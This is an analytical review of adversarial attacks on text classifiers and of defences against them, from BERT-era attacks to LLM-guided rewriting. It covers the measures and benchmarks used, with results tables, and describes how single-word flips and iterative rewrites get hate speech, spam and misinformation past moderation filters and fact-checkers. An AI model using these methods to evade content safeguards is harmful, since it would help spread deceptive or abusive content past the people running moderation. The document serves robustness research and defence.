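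Neither version reports an adaptive attack. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave a text just across the decision boundary, where the detector is designed to catch it. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep making changes until the classifier was confident of the wrong answer, or choose the successful edited text with the lowest sensitivity. The published figures don't measure how well the detector would work against such an attacker. The detector also needs access to the classifier's internals, whereas *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes a black-box detector that looks for replaced words.

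### Rewriting texts before classification

A detector that finds a suspicious word can try to replace it. In *Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)*, Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba (2023) do this for BERT and RoBERTa and pass difficult cases to a human analyst. Their method raised median accuracy on adversarial examples from zero to 92.98%. Accuracy started at zero because these examples had all fooled the undefended classifier. Yoo and Qi's retrained BERT also did very well on old examples of this kind, but failed against a new search for adversarial examples.

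Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, skip detection and rewrite every text. They trained T5, a Google language model that turns one text into another, to undo TextFooler's edits. If TextFooler changed "dull" and then "wooden", the training data included the text after the first change and again after the second, each paired with the original. They also trained T5 to leave unaltered texts unchanged. The method resembles Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser but covers synonyms as well as misspellings.

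Gupta and colleagues then ran five attacks against the rewriter and a BERT classifier combined, with no limit on queries, so each attack could search for edits that survive the rewriting. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed and the classifier's accuracy on clean text.

| Texts | Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | None | 92.4 | 4.8 | 13.4 | 33.9 | 18.6 |
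| | Rewriter | 92.0 | 24.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| News topics | None | 94.9 | 18.2 | 43.2 | 84.8 | 38.9 |
| | Rewriter | 94.7 | 73.0 | 63.9 | 87.3 | 49.7 |

The rewriter helped a great deal on news items and barely reduced clean accuracy. On film reviews, TextFooler still succeeded about three times in four. The rewriter also worked for classifiers it had not trained with. After training on film reviews for BERT, it raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks from 5.0% to 25.1% on RoBERTa, and from 18.2% to 30.8% on a BERT news classifier. Larger rewriters did better but needed more computing. The average over five attacks on film reviews rose from 21.9% with 60 million parameters to 45.9% with 3 billion. Even the standard version took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that changes only the classifier's last layer.

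Gupta and colleagues did not test an attack designed to exploit the rewriter, and they advise anyone using it to check for this vulnerability. They expect such an attack to be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's scores. Hiding the scores may not help much, because an attacker needs only the final label or probability to learn which kinds of edits the rewriter fails to undo, and could then use those from the start.

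### SHIELD and an attack that searches elsewhere

Le, Park and Lee (2020) designed SHIELD, the defence that took 22 milliseconds, to confuse attacks that make many queries. They replaced a classifier's last layer with five small predictors, called experts, and combined the experts' answers using weights that depend partly on the text and partly on chance. Two queries with nearly the same text may therefore rely on different experts, so an attacker can't be sure whether a change in probability came from the edit or from the weights. They report that SHIELD improved accuracy against 14 black-box attacks by 15% to 70% in relative terms, while performance on unedited text stayed about the same.

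Gupta and colleagues found much less benefit from SHIELD than originally reported. On short film reviews, the share of TextFooler attacks that failed rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 88.8%. The settings differed, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it shows that a defence's published gain may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

*SEP-Attack* avoids SHIELD's randomness by searching on stand-in models. For an attack on BERT, these are ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. It varies their weights between rounds so that the altered texts don't all exploit the same weakness. In each round, it changes more words than its limit allows, then undoes the changes that matter least. It ranks the resulting texts by whether they would still fool the stand-ins after small further changes, on the theory that such texts are more likely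 to fool an unfamiliar model too. It queries the target only after this search, with up to ten of the best versions.

The attack succeeded against SHIELD on 97.9% of IMDb reviews and 47.1% of news items. The researchers also attacked a BERT model trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip. The next table adds after-attack accuracy, calculated from the success rates and clean accuracies. All figures are percentages.

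| Classifier | News: attack success | News: after-attack accuracy | IMDb: attack success | IMDb: after-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.8 | 38.3 | 99.1 | 0.8 |
| BERT with SHIELD | 47.1 | 46.6 | 97.9 | 1.8 |
| BERT trained on HotFlip's examples | 33.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 13.1 |

SHIELD gave hardly any protection on long reviews. It changes only the network's last layer, so edits that exploit the earlier layers probably still work whichever experts are used. Adversarial training gave more protection on both kinds of text, though attacks still succeeded on most reviews.

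TextFooler succeeded against SHIELD on only 4.1% of the IMDb reviews in the same experiment, mostly because it was limited to 100 queries per review, which is too few even to rank the words of an average one. With the same limit, it succeeded on just 7.1% of the reviews against undefended BERT. Its low success rate against SHIELD is therefore weak evidence that SHIELD works well against ordinary attacks.

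SEP-Attack's success rates also need checking, because its evaluation didn't ask human readers to judge the edits and some of the sample edits change the meaning. One makes a film review less favourable by turning "good performances" into "adequate performances", and another turns an employers' "organisation" into "organisms". The 97.9% success rate shows that random answers don't stop an attack that searches elsewhere, but the share of reviews that an attacker could successfully alter without changing their meaning is probably lower.

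### Language models as classifiers

The same attack also worked on the large language models Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 when researchers asked them to classify texts. All three are much older than the leading models of late 2026. The table compares them with BERT, in per cent.

| Classifier | News: clean accuracy | News: attack success | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
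| BERT | 93.0 | 58.8 | 97.1 | 93.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0 | 41.6 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4 | 32.3 | 95.0 | 64.4 |

The language models resisted the edits better than BERT, even though they were less accurate on ordinary news items. They may not be harder to fool in general, though. Two of the stand-in models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are closely related to BERT, so edits that mislead them are more likely to mislead BERT than Llama.

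Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false claims. They began with PromptAttack, an earlier method in which a language model, without guidance, adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases the text. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts for either model.

Their own attack divides the work among several language models. One explains why the classifier gave its answer, a second turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks that the new version is similar enough to the original. If the attempt fails, the models use the result to try again, up to eight times. The attacker needs to see only the classifier's label. The attack cost an average of seven cents per text on GPT-4o.

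| Task | GPT-4o: PromptAttack success (%) | GPT-4o: guided rewriting success (%) | Llama-3-70B: guided rewriting success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 1.0 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| Second spam collection | 0.0 | 47.4 | 61.3 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 0.0 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| Toxic comments | 0.0 | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| False claims | 1.2 | 65.5 | 100.0 |

PromptAttack's failure suggests that casual misspellings and synonyms were no longer enough to fool a good language model by 2024. It doesn't prove that these models withstand small edits, because PromptAttack doesn't search as hard as SEP-Attack or Guo and colleagues' LBA.

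The success of guided rewriting is harder to interpret. If a rewriter removes the insults from a hateful post, the classifier is right to change its label. Sultana and colleagues used a language model to judge whether rewrites kept the original meaning, and found that Llama gave high similarity scores to some texts that kept only fragments of the original. This happened mainly in a simpler version of the attack. GPT-4o was a better judge, but a model's similarity score can't establish that a post is still hateful or that a spam message still advertises anything.

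None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. A newer model should be a better classifier, but Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to improve too, because the attacker can use the newer model to rewrite the text.

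## Attacks and defences that change a single word

Guided rewriting can replace most of a text, and TextFooler typically changed nine or ten words in a news item, but much smaller edits are often enough. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted the words that TextFooler, BAE and CLARE changed in their adversarial examples against BERT. CLARE, a 2021 attack, uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words. On film reviews, 49% of TextFooler's successes changed only one word, as did about two thirds of BAE's and CLARE's. On news items, the shares were 17% for TextFooler, 36% for BAE and 39% for CLARE. Veeramachaneni, the senior author, told Chandler that "most of the time" the change was a single word, which is true of BAE and CLARE on reviews but of none of the three attacks on news.

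The same words also kept coming up. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made BERT classify business news as technology news. Knowing such a word lets an attacker skip most of the search, and it shows a developer a flaw worth fixing because it affects many texts. In *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, a 2023 MIT thesis, Xu had already proposed an attack based on such words and reported that training on its output made classifiers more robust. Xu and colleagues published the study, which also defines measures of the weakness, in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025.

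### Flip capability and robustness

Take the training texts that a classifier gets right, and any word w from its vocabulary. In each text, put w in place of the first word, then in place of the second instead, and so on to the end. If at least one of these versions gets the wrong label, w can flip the text. The flip capability of w, written κ (kappa), is the share of texts it can flip:

κ(w) = (number of texts that w can flip) / (number of texts).

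The classifier's robustness, written ρ (rho), is the share of all text-word pairs in which the word can't change the text's predicted label when placed at any position.

The following invented example has four business news texts and a vocabulary of three words. A 1 means that the word can flip the classifier's label for the text.

| Text | online | match | steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 |
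| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

There are 12 pairs, and in 8 of them the word can't flip the text, so ρ = 8/12, or 0.67. The average flip capability is (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and subtracting it from 1 gives the same answer. This works for any table. Let A_ij be 1 if word j can flip text i and 0 otherwise, with n texts and m words. Then

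ρ = 1 − (1/nm) Σ_ij A_ij = 1 − (1/m) Σ_j [(1/n) Σ_i A_ij] = 1 − (1/m) Σ_j κ(w_j).

The middle step only adds up the table column by column.

ρ can rise without attacks succeeding less often. In the example, an attacker who can try all three words succeeds on three of the four texts. If retraining stopped "match" from flipping the first text, ρ would rise to 0.75, but the attacker would still succeed on the same three texts because "online" also flips the first one.

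### How many words can flip a text

Xu and colleagues first measured κ by brute force for two BERT classifiers, one for news and one for film reviews. They left out punctuation and word fragments, which reduced BERT's vocabulary from about 30,000 entries to 20,000. An average news text has 43 words, so it has about 860,000 versions with one word replaced. Testing 1,000 news texts took 197 hours on one Nvidia V100 GPU, and the reviews took 115 hours.

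*Single Word Change is All You Need* reports a ρ of 90.9% for news and 83.8% for reviews. Even at these high scores, about 1,800 different words could flip the average news text and about 3,200 the average review. 95% of the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the news texts and 12.4% of the reviews. The paper says the top 0.1% of words could flip as many as 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews, but an appendix gives "Linux" alone a flip capability of 49% on news, so 38.7% can't be the maximum. It may be the lowest value within the top 0.1%.

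The study found that each word in a small group, a tenth of 1% of the vocabulary, could flip up to about half of the texts, and that thousands of other words can flip the same texts. Chandler writes instead that these words could account for almost half of all the flips in some applications. They can account for at most 0.1/16.2, or 0.6%, of all the flips, because an average word could flip 16.2% of the reviews.

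Almost any word can flip many texts, partly because the definition allows it to be placed wherever it is most effective, so the word it replaces may matter more than the new word itself. If "table" replaces "dull" in a one-line review that calls the plot dull, the edit removes the criticism. Both κ and ρ count this as a flip because neither measures whether the meaning or the correct label is preserved. On reviews, the ten words with the highest flip capability were mostly negative ones such as "never". Replacing "always" with "never" can reverse a review's verdict, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

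The news results are better evidence of a fault. Seven of the ten most powerful words for news had to do with technology, and changing one word of a sports report to "Linux" doesn't make it technology news. These words weren't needed to classify news either, since BERT's accuracy hardly fell when the researchers deleted them from texts that contained them. Accuracy fell further on reviews, but stayed above 70% for eight of the ten words. BERT had evidently learned to give a few words far too much weight.

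### The gradient shortcut

Few developers would spend 197 GPU hours on testing one classifier, and κ has to be measured again for every new classifier and dataset. Xu and colleagues therefore use gradients to guess which replacements are worth testing. They hide the word at position k behind a marker and run the classifier forwards and backwards once. This gives the probability p of the correct label and the gradient g of log p with respect to the marker's embedding. For any word w, the estimated log probability after putting w in that position is

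u = log p + g · (e_w − e_marker),

where e_w and e_marker are the two embeddings. Suppose that p is 0.90 with the word hidden, so that log p is about −0.1, and that the dot product for "online" is −2.2. Then u is about −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10, and "online" is well worth testing there.

For an average news text, this takes 43 forward and 43 backward passes, followed by 860,000 dot products, which take far less computation than running the classifier. The program then tests real replacements, starting with the lowest estimates, until 512 in a row have failed. In a second round, it tries the words that have already flipped the most texts with the same label. It tests each word only at its most promising position and again stops after 512 consecutive failures.

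The program counts anything it doesn't test as a failed attack, so it can underestimate κ and overestimate ρ but never the reverse. On ordinary BERT, it estimated ρ at 91.5% for news and 86.4% for reviews. A brute-force search, which gives the exact values, showed that the program had found about 93% of the possible flips on news and 84% on reviews. The researchers ran that search only on ordinary BERT. The error may be larger for retrained classifiers, whose gradients may be a worse guide, and this would make a defence look better than it is.

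### SP-Attack

SP-Attack, short for single-word perturbation attack, takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability and considers each of them at every position. An average news text therefore has 43 × 50 = 2,150 candidate versions. The attack tests candidates from this pool until it has tried them all or found 50 that change the label. It gives each of the successful ones the score

3 × (cosine similarity to the original) − 20 × (perplexity of the new text / perplexity of the original)

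and returns the one with the highest score. The similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case BERT, so the second term penalises awkward wording. The researchers count a result as a success only if its similarity is above 0.8.

The table gives attack success rates against BERT, in per cent.

| Attack | News | Film reviews |
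|---|---|---|
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CLARE, any number of words | 84.4 | 90.0 |
| CLARE, successes with one word | 32.6 | 59.6 |
| TextFooler, any number of words | 65.2 | 72.4 |
| TextFooler, successes with one word | 11.1 | 35.6 |

SP-Attack did about as well by changing one word as CLARE did by changing several. The one-word figures for CLARE and TextFooler are less informative, because neither attack searches specifically for one-word changes.

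On film reviews, SP-Attack used 470 queries per text, compared with 1,460 for CLARE, but estimating κ beforehand took a further 12,242 queries for each text in the sample. With a sample of 1,000 texts, the size used elsewhere in the study, this preparation takes about 12 million queries, so an attacker would have to attack more than 12,000 reviews before SP-Attack needed fewer queries in total than CLARE. A smaller sample might give a good enough list of words.

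Paid workers judged 100 texts from each dataset on which SP-Attack, CLARE and TextFooler had all succeeded, with two people judging each version. The workers judged that the original label still applied in 87% of cases for SP-Attack's news texts and 93% for its reviews, compared with 82% and 83% for CLARE and 80% and 69% for TextFooler. If the results held for all of SP-Attack's successes, changing one word would have made BERT misclassify about 72% of the news texts and 87% of the reviews while the original label still applied. These estimates may be too high, because texts on which all three attacks succeed are probably the easiest to alter without changing the correct label.

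The evidence that SP-Attack preserved the meaning is weaker. When asked whether the two versions were similar, the workers gave it an average rating of 3.47 on news, between "not sure" and "agree", and 4.02 on reviews. Morris and colleagues had warned that asking about similarity favours attacks. The two workers who judged each pair gave the same rating only 31% of the time on news and 42% on reviews.

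Automatic checks can't make up for this. The documentation for *Fibber*, a software library from the same MIT group, the Data to AI Lab, shows another of its attacks rewriting a favourable review of *The Avengers*. One version changes "a good movie" to "a bad movie", yet the Universal Sentence Encoder rates its similarity to the original at 0.91, well above SP-Attack's minimum. The BERT classifier correctly labelled this version negative. Chandler reports that a large language model checks whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the published experiments relied on the sentence encoder and on BERT's perplexity scores.

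### Who could use such an attack

An outsider can't normally compute the list of powerful words, because estimating κ requires the classifier's gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it, and a list of 50 words is easy to pass on. An attacker who has the list needs to see only the classifier's labels. An outsider might also compute the list on a stand-in model, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether words that are powerful against one classifier are also powerful against another.

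*PivotAttack* (2026) describes a more recent attack that uses only predicted labels, not gradients. It searches each text for "pivot words", which usually preserve the label if they are kept while other words change, and concentrates its synonym swaps on them. The search uses early results to choose what to try next. Because PivotAttack has to find the pivot words separately for each text, it gives the attacker no list to reuse, unlike SP-Attack, which looks for words that change the labels of many texts.

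Single-word edits can also mislead search engines that use neural networks to rank documents. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) raised a chosen document in the ranking by inserting or substituting one word closely related to the search query. They report success rates of up to 91% against rankers based on BERT and on monoT5, a ranker built from Google's T5. A wrong ranking is harder to identify than a wrong label, though, because adding a word related to the query may make the document slightly more relevant.

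### SP-Defense

Developers have their own classifier's gradients, so they can look for powerful words more easily than attackers can. SP-Defense continues to train an already trained classifier on texts with one word replaced, keeping the original labels. It makes the replacements in three ways:

- **Gradient-based:** the program picks the replacement that it expects to lower the probability of the correct label most. It starts from the original text instead of hiding each word in turn, so one forward and one backward pass cover all positions.
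- **Random:** a random word from the vocabulary replaces a random word in the text.
- **Special words:** the program inserts a word that is much more common under another label, by a factor of about 2.7 if the logarithms in the definition are natural ones. This covers words missing from the classifier's vocabulary, which the other two methods can't reach.

Half of each training batch consists of gradient-based examples, and the other half mixes random replacements, special words and unaltered texts. Training BERT this way took 1.1 to 1.4 hours per dataset, compared with 3.5 to 15 hours for A2T, the earlier method for reducing the computation that adversarial training needs.

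The table shows clean accuracy and the success rate of SP-Attack for BERT, in per cent.

| Texts | Clean accuracy, before → after SP-Defense | Attack success: no defence | Random swaps | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7 → 94.3 | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 |
| Film reviews | 87.7 → 87.5 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
| Second set of film reviews | 80.6 → 79.3 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
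| Hate speech | 94.5 → 93.7 | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 |

On news, after-attack accuracy rose from about 16% to 63%, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. Chandler describes this result as a fall in attack success from 66% to 33.7%, but the 66% was measured after training on random swaps, not on undefended BERT. On the first set of reviews, after-attack accuracy rose from about 6% to 33%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which would be worth accepting even if attackers sent only 1% of the texts. Most attacks on the defended review classifiers still succeeded, and on the second set SP-Defense did hardly better than A2T.

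Xu and colleagues don't describe checking that the replacements used for training preserve the meaning. Yoo and Qi suspected that meaning-changing replacements had lowered their own classifier's clean accuracy. SP-Defense's small effect on clean accuracy suggests that changing one word at a time did little damage of this kind. On sentiment tasks, it may still have taught the classifier to ignore some words that should count, which might partly explain why accuracy fell on both sets of reviews.

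### Where the defence did not help

For DistilBERT, SP-Defense cut attack success from 89.9% to 43.1% on news and from 94.2% to 68.4% on hate speech. On the first set of reviews it made no difference, with 73.2% before and 73.4% after. The 73.2% is oddly low, since the same attack succeeded on 93.5% of these reviews against BERT and 85.9% against RoBERTa. Training DistilBERT on random swaps or with A2T even seemed to raise attack success, to 92.2% and 88.8% respectively. The undefended DistilBERT may have been unusually robust by chance, and repeating each kind of training several times would show whether it was.

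In the same test, DistilBERT's ρ rose from 85.6% to 99.8% on training reviews and from 72.7% to 79.6% on test reviews. The classifier therefore became more robust by the study's measure while the attack succeeded just as often, as in the three-word example. This can happen because ρ averages over the whole vocabulary, but an attacker uses only the most effective words. To judge how a classifier will fare under attack, a developer should look at the words with the highest κ and at the success rate. ρ is mainly useful for comparing how widespread the weakness is.

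With BERT, SP-Defense raised ρ by 13.4 points on training reviews but by only 5.9 on test reviews. The extra training used 640,000 texts (20,000 batches of 32), mostly altered copies of the same few thousand reviews, so the classifier may have learned to resist edits to those reviews in particular. The study's headline average gains in ρ, 14.6% for BERT and 13.9% for DistilBERT, come from training texts. On test texts, the average gains were 8.7% and 8.4%.

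RoBERTa improved more than the other two models on three of the four datasets. The attack success rate fell from 78.7% to 14.9% on news and from 85.9% to 26.9% on the first set of reviews, but rose from 68.1% to 70.8% on the second set.

SP-Defense gave little protection against attacks that can change several words. For BERT on news, TextFooler's success rate fell from 65.2% to 60.9% and CLARE's from 84.4% to 81.4%. A2T did better against both. SP-Defense's largest gains were on the first set of reviews, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 72.4% to 60.1% and CLARE's from 90.0% to 80.4%. On news, CLARE's one-word successes fell much further, from 32.6% to 19.0%, so the training mainly protected the classifier against the kind of edit it was trained on.

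An attacker who knew about the defence could also use a longer list. SP-Attack tries only 50 words, while the defended news classifier's ρ of 97.4% means that, on average, at least 500 words could still flip a training text. Those flips may be concentrated in a minority of texts, and many would fail the checks on similarity and wording. But the study doesn't report results for a list of 500 words or for two changes per text, so 33.7% is best read as the success rate of one fixed attack.

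### The released tools

The tools are meant for people who run classifiers. A bank that screens its chatbot's replies for financial advice, as in Chandler's example, could use SP-Attack to find the words that most often get such advice past its classifier, then retrain with SP-Defense and test again. The list of words may be more useful than the attack's success rate, because an employee can read 50 words and judge which should affect the classifier so strongly.

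Both tools seem to be part of Fibber, a library from Data to AI Lab. Its latest listed release, from June 2022, added an attack called SAPStrategy and a defence called SAPDStrategy. These are apparently earlier names for the same methods, since one table in the study still calls the defence "SAP-Defense". The lab developed and tested the library on Python 3.6 to 3.8, which no longer receive updates, so a company would probably have to adapt the code before using it.

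No other group appears to have published work using SP-Attack or SP-Defense so far, though companies may have tried them without reporting it. The results therefore rest on the developers' own tests of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, all released in 2018 or 2019. Xu and colleagues left large language models to future work. Their method of measuring κ requires a model's gradients, so it would be possible to use it on a language model with public weights but not on one that customers can only query.

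## Rewriting whole claims to mislead misinformation detectors

Someone who wants to spread a false story can rewrite whole sentences instead of changing a word or two, as long as readers still come away believing the same thing. Language models can now do this in seconds, and since 2024 researchers have been using them to test misinformation detectors.

### Authors who try again

Large platforms use text classifiers to remove posts automatically or to choose which ones human moderators see. This gives some authors a reason to disguise their posts that few writers of film reviews have. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* that an author who sees a post rejected is likely to modify it and try again. The author learns from each removal that one particular wording failed, so posting works as a query to the classifier that returns only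 its decision.

*Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) gives an example modelled on messages that circulated in Poland in 2020. A filter blocks the headline "Radioactive dust approaching after fire in a Ukrainian power plant!", so the writer replaces "approaching" with "coming". The attack succeeds if the filter lets the new version through, because the new headline will cause the same panic.

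### How BODEGA scores an attack

The same paper introduces BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on four kinds of classifier. The first predicts from a news article's style whether it comes from a strongly partisan website. The second detects whether a sentence from a newspaper uses a propaganda technique such as name-calling. The third is the only one that checks a statement against evidence, classifying a claim as supported or refuted by passages from Wikipedia. The fourth predicts from a Twitter post and its replies whether the post spreads a rumour.

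BODEGA gives attackers a lot of help. They see the classifier's probabilities, know its training data and may send any number of queries. They may also alter everything the classifier reads, including Wikipedia passages and other users' replies. The researchers defend this by arguing that anyone can edit Wikipedia or reply from an anonymous account. However, few people posting false claims would manage both in time.

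The score for each altered text multiplies three numbers:

score = (1 if the label changed, otherwise 0) × (similarity of meaning) × (similarity of characters).

The similarity of meaning comes from BLEURT, a Google model that compares a machine-generated sentence with a reference sentence. The similarity of characters is

1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text).

Changing "approaching" to "coming" in the 67-character headline takes seven character edits, so this factor is 1 − 7/67, or 0.90. If the BLEURT rating for similarity of meaning were 0.80 and the label changed, the overall score would be 0.72.

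The last factor penalises thorough rewriting even when it preserves the meaning. This made little difference to SCPN, a 2018 program and the only attack in the first tests that paraphrased whole texts, because its output was poor anyway. It changed the label of 82% of the partisan news articles, but the BLEURT score for similarity of meaning was only 0.09. Attacks that replaced single words did much better. BERT-Attack scored highest on three of the four tasks, and the genetic attack scored highest on the fourth, propaganda.

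A high score doesn't guarantee that the attack preserved the meaning. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring texts for each of four tasks from BERT-Attack's run against an LSTM. The attack had seriously changed the meaning of 14 of the 80, including eight of the 20 rumours. In one claim, it changed the year given for the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. The score is high because only one character changed, but the classifier should change its answer. The attack's other texts had lower scores and may well have been worse.

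### Whether larger models were safer

The benchmark's researchers attacked an LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a Google language model from 2024. The table shows the best attack's score against each classifier when the goal was to make it accept content it had correctly recognised as unreliable. Lower scores mean a safer classifier.

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
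|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

On fact checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against the larger Gemma than against BERT, although Gemma was more accurate on unedited text. The researchers conclude that newer language models are usually more vulnerable than their predecessors, but their figures are more mixed. The larger Gemma was much less vulnerable than BERT on partisan news. It was also less vulnerable on propaganda when any change of label counted as a success (0.44 against 0.50).

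The models differed in training as well as size. To save computing, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in the Gemma models, at reduced numerical precision, whereas they trained BERT in the ordinary way. The experiment shows that a larger model can be easier to fool, so developers have to test each classifier they use. It can't show how robustness changes with size in general, and it provides little evidence about models released since.

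### A contest against a retrained classifier

In 2024 the organisers of CheckThat!, an annual competition in detecting misinformation, invited teams to attack classifiers for the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth, detecting tweets that support false claims about COVID-19. Six teams took part. For each task, they attacked an LSTM, BERT and a third classifier that the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline.

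The third classifier was RoBERTa after adversarial training. The organisers trained it for one round on ordinary texts, ran BERT-Attack on the training data, and trained it for a second round on the original texts and the successful adversarial examples. For partisan news, they could attack only 6,000 of the 60,235 training articles.

The table shows the percentage of labels that four attacks changed, first for ordinary BERT and then for the retrained RoBERTa. OpenFact, TextTrojaners and TurQUaz are teams. The figures include texts the classifier got wrong before the attack, so they aren't quite attack success rates.

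| Task | BERT-Attack | TurQUaz | OpenFact | TextTrojaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 96 → 67 | 84 → 47 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Propaganda | 70 → 32 | 68 → 26 | 97 → 93 | 99 → 97 |
| Fact checking | 77 → 79 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Rumours | 44 → 41 | 38 → 28 | 78 → 71 | 80 → 87 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 74 → 68 | 96 → 75 | 91 → 99 | 98 → 100 |

The retrained classifier was much more robust on propaganda and partisan news against BERT-Attack, which had supplied its training examples. It also did better on most tasks against TurQUaz, which altered characters and split words. Retraining had almost no effect on how many labels the two strongest word-level attacks changed, though they often needed more queries. TextTrojaners needed an average of 4,097 queries per propaganda sentence for BERT and 10,287 for RoBERTa. The LSTM was the easiest target, and TextTrojaners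 changed at least 97% of its labels on every task.

Some of RoBERTa's advantage over BERT may come from differences other than adversarial training. Including a RoBERTa without adversarial training in the same contest would have separated the two effects.

The ranking used each team's average BODEGA score across all tasks and classifiers. The organisers and participants also read 100 successful texts from each team, all from the attack on the RoBERTa fact-checking classifier, and judged whether each text kept its original meaning. The last column of the next table is the share of labels changed multiplied by the share of meanings kept, which estimates how often each team changed the label without changing the meaning.

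| Team | Average score | Labels changed (%) | Meaning kept (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.75 | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| TextTrojaners | 0.71 | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| TurQUaz | 0.49 | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Palöri | 0.48 | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| MMU_NLP | 0.38 | 68 | 96 | 65 |
| SINAI | 0.35 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

The top two teams in the official ranking almost never preserved the meaning. OpenFact often changed a date or place, which turns one factual claim into another. SINAI, which came last, replaced letters with look-alikes, and readers accepted 99 of its 100 texts. By this estimate, the contest's most dangerous attacks on fact checking were character-level edits, many of which a filter could undo by normalising the text.

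A swapped word does the most harm in fact checking, so the word-level teams may have preserved meaning better on other tasks. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that the retrained model was only slightly harder to attack. This is true of the number of labels changed, but it is unclear how much the training helped against edits that preserve meaning, because the organisers had people check only one task and one classifier.

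### Letting language models propose the changes

An attacker cannot realistically send thousands of queries to a real platform for one post, but can reduce the number needed by learning from earlier attempts. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes XARELLO, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to adjust its behaviour according to past successes and failures. After practising on many texts against one classifier, it can attack new texts with far fewer queries. Frequent updates to the classifier would make some of that practice useless.

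A second approach is to start with better candidate edits. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) describes TREPAT, which splits a text into sentences or phrases and uses a small language model to rephrase each one. The model might turn "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT then compares the two versions and extracts three separate changes: "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused", and "discontent" to "unease".

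The attack then applies these changes one at a time and runs the classifier on each version. After each step, it keeps the five versions that most lower the probability of the original label and builds on those. If it runs out of changes, it uses the language model to rephrase the best version so far. Because the changes are small, it can discard any part of a rephrasing it doesn't need.

The researchers allowed 50 queries per text because they had found estimates that social media sites let a user post 10 to 100 times a day. The table shows the percentage of BERT's labels that changed. A simpler version of TREPAT uses the language model's rephrasings whole.

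| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| Fact checking | 41 | 30.9 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3 | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 18.5 |

BERT-Attack fails on long articles because it uses up its 50 queries while still ranking the words. A version that picks words at random changed the label of 11.0% of the news articles, so part of TREPAT's lead comes from skipping the ranking. Whole rephrasings changed more labels than small changes did, but they scored lower on faithfulness, as measured by BLEURT, on every task. On propaganda, whole rephrasings scored 0.54 and small changes scored 0.71.

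Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival attack for the same task and classifier. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. These judgements are only relative, and many of the rival texts were bad. For example, one rival attack replaced the name of the newspaper *The Guardian* with "the forward". TREPAT also made odd changes, such as replacing "eight legs" with "eight hooves!" in a sentence about Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth. The language models also tended to replace crude words with euphemisms, which does not suit the tone or purpose of much political abuse.

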